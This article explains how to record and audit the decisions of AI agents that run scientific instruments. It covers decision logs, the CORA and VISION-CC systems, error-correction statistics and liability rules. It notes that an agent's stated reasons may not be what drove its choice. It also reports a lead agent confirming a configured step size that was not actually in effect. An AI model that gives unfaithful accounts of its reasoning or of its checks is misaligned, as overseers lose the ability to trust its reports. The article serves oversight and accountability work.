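A person who takes over from an agent has to be able to run the instrument. Hellert and colleagues want facilities to treat manual skill as an operational requirement and maintain it with training and periodic drills. A useful drill would be to interrupt an agent halfway through a scan of a test sample, put the instrument in a safe state, and finish the scan by hand.

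## What has to be recorded so that others can check what the agent did?

An ordinary instrument log contains commands, readbacks and data, but it rarely shows who proposed a change, who approved it, what evidence they relied on, or whether anyone later found it to be a mistake. Someone who takes over from an agent halfway through a scan, or a colleague who doubts the published result a year later, can see the positions and settings but not why the agent chose them.

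### What 118,000 measurements could not show

In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tried to work out from saved files how an atomic force microscope had been used between 2023 and 2026. The files contained about 118,000 images and spectra, with their times and instrument settings.

The researchers could reconstruct many habits. In sessions that seemed to be under manual control, for example, operators who moved to a new spot took a spectrum next 90% of the time. But the files did not record whether a person, a script or an agent was in control, so the researchers classed a session as automated if most measurements came at regular intervals and the settings seldom changed. This works for scripts, but it could easily misclassify a language-model agent as a person, because the agent takes a different amount of time over each decision and may change settings as often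 as a person does.

Kalinin and colleagues could match only about 20% of the records to a particular material, mostly from folder names. No file identified the probe either, so they looked for jumps in its calibration values to detect probe changes. Counting jumps of more than 25% gave 360 periods that might each belong to a different probe, while a 15% threshold gave 489. The files would not reveal a change to a nearly identical probe.

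Gaps like these can produce false results. A plot of the microscope's drive frequency against room temperature showed a pattern that could be mistaken for a thermal effect. The researchers then sorted the data into groups that probably reflect different states of the probe, and within the main groups, temperature explained at most 6% of the variation in drive frequency.

The archive contains the settings people chose but never their reasons. In the manual sessions, operators often imaged the same area again with different settings, presumably because they found the previous image inadequate. These retries took 31.8% of the measuring time, more than any other activity. The archive also lacks any tuning that nobody saved.

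### Recording the decision

Kalinin and colleagues recommend keeping three linked histories: of the sample, the instrument and the decisions. Their record of an agent's decision has nine parts, which the table shows for an invented case where an agent receives a streaked image and decides to scan again.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | A clear image of the boundaries between domains |
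| Evidence | Image 212, which has streaks |
| Objective | Less difference between the forward and backward scans |
| Possible actions | Scan more slowly; press harder; move elsewhere |
| Expected benefit and uncertainty | Scanning slowly will probably help; pressing harder might damage the tip |
| Chosen action | Repeat the scan at half speed |
| Delay | 9 seconds from the image to the command |
| Human override | None |
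| Outcome | The streaks remained, so the agent moved elsewhere |

The files in a conventional archive would show two images of the same place at different speeds, followed by one somewhere else.

Kalinin and colleagues also want the record to include failed and rejected actions. Some agent software already does part of this. Quailbot logs the calls it rejects, and Lightfall writes its agents' actions to a logbook. Kalinin and colleagues propose a lighter record for human operators, because nobody will explain every adjustment. Operators would give reasons only for important choices, such as changing the sample or ending an experiment.

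An agent's stated reason for a choice is text that the model produced, and it may not be what determined the choice. The record must therefore also include the evidence. If an agent reports that an image was streaked, someone checking its work should be able to open that image.

*CORA* (Gürsoy, 2026) describes software being developed at Argonne that would store such records for beamlines. In one example, an agent watching salty water freeze inside a porous sample sees a growing front of ice and proposes switching from a 1.1× lens to a 5× lens. The software checks the proposal against limits that a named operator set in advance, and a second agent makes the switch. The log records this as four events within 0.4 seconds, including the sample's radiation dose so far. A user can then ask why the lens changed and get the events back in order.

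CORA's record identifies both the agent that acted and the person whose permission it used. Nobody can edit an entry afterwards, because the database accepts only additions. In May 2026, CORA was still in a pilot and was not yet handling normal beamline traffic.

### One scientist and a team of agents

VISION-CC, the agent team at Brookhaven's beamline 11-BM, keeps a more complete record. It saves every message the agents exchange with the scientist and with one another.

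In all three sessions, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A lead agent divided the scientist's requests among four specialist agents. One operated the beamline through Bluesky, one analysed the X-ray scattering patterns, one steered the measurements with a Gaussian process, and one produced plots and reports.

The main sample was a film of tiny semiconductor rods. Upright rods scatter X-rays into a pattern with sixfold symmetry, while flat rods produce one with twofold symmetry. The scientist first looked for places where the rods stood upright, then for the boundary of an unusual region, and finally for the direction of the upright and flat rods across the film. In the last session, the map showed the direction of the flat rods changing gradually through most of 180° around what looked like a defect.

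Three ordinary programs ran the measurements by passing text files to one another. The first chose a position, the second moved the sample and took the data, and the third analysed them. The agents wrote and changed these programs. Luthra and colleagues counted 445 edits over the three sessions, affecting about 27,000 lines of code. One scientist could hardly have reviewed all these edits during the beamtime, so a record that others can check later is especially valuable.

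The scientist asked for 23 changes to experiments that were already running, such as a new search region. The median time from request to first measurement was 22 minutes overall, but it ranged from 15 minutes in the first session to 53 in the third, when the requests were more complex. The overall median was 12 minutes when counted from the scientist's final approval. The researchers recall that such changes used to take a few hours each at this beamline, but this is not a timed comparison. A first measurement shows that the experiment was running again, but doesn't establish whether the change worked.

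### How the audit works

After the experiments, Luthra and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to turn 4,794 messages into a record of who had contributed what. The audit has five steps:

1. It labels each message by its main purpose, such as an idea, a decision, a finding or a correction. Two copies of the model do this with differently worded instructions and without seeing who sent the message.
2. It extracts the separate contributions, called *events*, because a long message can contain several. Two passes look for them. If only one pass finds an event, two out of three further checks must confirm it.
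3. It links the events. A decision may take up someone's idea or rely on a finding. A correction points to the original error, the message that first caught it and the message that reported the fix.
4. It searches later messages to find out what happened to each idea and correction, including whether anyone reversed a decision.
5. It connects decisions to changes in the code, and those changes to results. This is possible because the transcripts contain the old and new text of every edit that the agents made with their editing tools, with its time and author.

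In the second session, the scientist noticed an extra peak in measurement 460. The lead agent agreed and asked the analysis agent to compare it with neighbouring measurements. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak. The agent then saw from the plot roughly where the peak was and wrote a second script that located it. The team later used this peak to find the boundary of the unusual region. An instrument log would show that the scan moved to a new area, but readers can use the audit to trace the move back to the scientist's remark.

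The audit linked 226 of the scientist's 557 decisions to edits in the code. The agents typically began the first edit 3 or 4 minutes after the decision.

### Who found the mistakes?

The audit found 392 corrections. In each session, 59% to 68% of them involved more than one participant in making, catching or fixing the error. The scientist caught 20% of the errors in the first session, 9% in the second and 18% in the third. The lead agent made the most errors and caught many of them itself.

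The scientist made mistakes too, 21 in all. One was a value that was off by a factor of ten. The lead agent spotted the error and the analysis agent confirmed it.

In the second session, in which the scientist caught the smallest share, the lead agent could keep only a fifth as much text in its working memory as in the other sessions, so the software had to condense its history 21 times instead of once or twice. The specialist agents corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the smaller memory may explain this, which would be hard to suspect from the X-ray data alone.

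These percentages cover only errors that somebody corrected. An error that the scientist and all the agents missed would probably not appear in the audit. The count also weights a typing mistake the same as a fault in the steering, and about a third or more of the corrections in each session changed only what someone believed, not the code or settings. The scientist's share is therefore a poor measure of how much the experiment depended on having a person there.

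### A step of 0.01 or 0.05 millimetres

In the third session, the scientist caught an error that the lead agent had missed. The steering program's minimum distance between measurement points was set to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed this setting. But when the scientist looked at a plot of the measured positions, the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. The steering agent then found that its program was not applying the setting correctly, and fixed the code.

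The lead agent checked the value in the configuration, but only the measured positions could show whether the program was using it. This is the same kind of mistake as reading a motor's setpoint instead of its readback.

The error probably did little harm because the X-ray beam was 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres wide, so points 0.05 millimetres apart overlapped. With a much narrower beam, the coarse grid could have left gaps in the map.

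Ordinary code could have found the problem quickly. If the program had been choosing evenly among positions 0.01 millimetres apart, about one coordinate in five would have fallen on the coarser grid. Five measurement points have ten coordinates, and the chance that all ten would fall on that grid is about 1 in 10 million. But a check like this only helps if someone thinks of it beforehand, and the scientist noticed the pattern without looking for that fault.

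To reconstruct the error, a checker needs the requested step, the configured value, the measured positions, the plot and the code change. Without the messages, the checker could see that the grid had changed but might conclude that the scientist had asked for a finer one.

### How far can the audit be trusted?

Language models did most of the labelling, and the model used for the audit came from the same company as the agents it audited. Two copies of this model agreed closely, which mainly shows that the model was consistent. Luthra and colleagues therefore compared the results with those of two people and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Judging by their initials, the two people co-authored the paper.

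The people chose the same purpose for 57% of a sample of 60 messages. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers used a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, which must have been about 19%. That gives κ = (0.57 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or 0.47, which researchers conventionally call moderate. Agreement between the audit and each person was similar, at 0.44 and 0.48. The sample deliberately included 17 difficult messages, so agreement on ordinary ones may be better.

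Agreement was weaker on whether a message contained interpretation or only routine coordination. In one sample of ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, the audit classified 90% as containing interpretation, while the two people classified 65% and 49% that way. The paper's claim that 61–67% of all messages involved interpretation or judgment is therefore very approximate.

The main result about corrections is better supported. One person checked 21 complete chains from an error to its correction and accepted 18. When Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that both OpenAI models accepted, 58–70% involved more than one participant, almost the same share as before. The evidence on decisions is weaker. The same person accepted 8 of 13 chains, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to more than 80%.

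The transcripts also have gaps because the scientist could type commands directly into the beamline's usual terminal. The reasons for those commands would not necessarily appear in any message. A complete record would have to combine the transcripts with Bluesky's log.

Outsiders can check only part of the work. The researchers have published the audit's definitions and instructions, some of the X-ray data from the second session and an edited excerpt of that session's audit. The full record is available on request, subject to the facility's security policy. A newcomer in the scientist's place might not have recognised the grid as a fault, so the division of work could have been quite different.

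### Who answers for an agent's action?

Nobody had to take responsibility for the step-size error, because it did no lasting damage. But if a similar fault in code written by an agent left the shutter open and destroyed a visitor's only sample, the visitor, the beamline staff, the facility and the company that supplied the model could all have contributed to the loss.

Current rules mostly hold the person using the AI responsible. The US Department of Energy's generative AI policy, *DOE P 203.1* (2025), gives users "ultimate responsibility" for the outputs they rely on in the department's work. SLAC holds people "legally and professionally responsible" for every action taken under their credentials. It also prohibits fully autonomous actions such as merging code or deploying changes, and requires a person to review and apply these by hand. SLAC wrote these rules for general computing, but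 if applied to a beamline, they would probably prohibit VISION-CC's method, in which agents edited the programs of a running experiment.

Visiting scientists also work under a contract between their institution and the laboratory. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement*, last revised in 2010, does not mention AI, but it makes the visitor's institution responsible for the acts and omissions of its employees, consultants and representatives. That list does not cover an agent, but it does cover a scientist who starts one and leaves it unattended, so the institution would probably be responsible for that decision. The institution must also compensate the laboratory for damage to the extent that its people's negligence caused it.

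If the facility provides the agent, a visitor whose sample is ruined by the agent's ordinary mistake might receive nothing. The agreement warns visitors that their materials may be damaged or lost, and it makes the laboratory responsible for their property only in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But beamline staff cannot leave everything to the user, because visitors work under the laboratory's supervision and control, and the laboratory can stop their work if they break its rules.

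Neither Brookhaven's agreement nor SLAC's rules give the model's supplier any responsibility for an experiment. The supplier's liability would depend on its contract with the laboratory and on the law.

It would be reasonable to hold the user responsible for the goal, the information about the sample and any approval they gave, and the facility responsible for the tools, limits and interlocks. In the example of the open shutter, the record should show whether the visitor approved a plan with too long an exposure or the facility's software failed to enforce a correct limit. Without that evidence, the visitor could be blamed simply because the agent was using their account.

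*Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows* (Britton, Cappello and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, recommends recording who gave the agent its authority, what that authority covered, when it expired, which tools and data the agent used, and what it did. The guidance is not binding. AI produced much of the draft's first version, and people are still reviewing it.

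Britton and colleagues prefer that, where possible, agents act for a particular user but send their requests through a service run by the facility. The record would then contain the user's request and the facility's decision to allow it. Such a record is harder to keep when an experiment uses several laboratories, each with its own accounts and logs. Hellert and colleagues call auditable delegation across facilities a key remaining challenge. They also want logs to include what an agent read, which would help staff trace a bad setting to an old note.

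The record should also include the versions of the model and harness, because a change in either can alter the agent's behaviour. VISION-CC's records show that Claude Code went from version 2.1.224 to 2.1.226 during the third session, but nobody logged the model's reasoning-effort setting for the first session.
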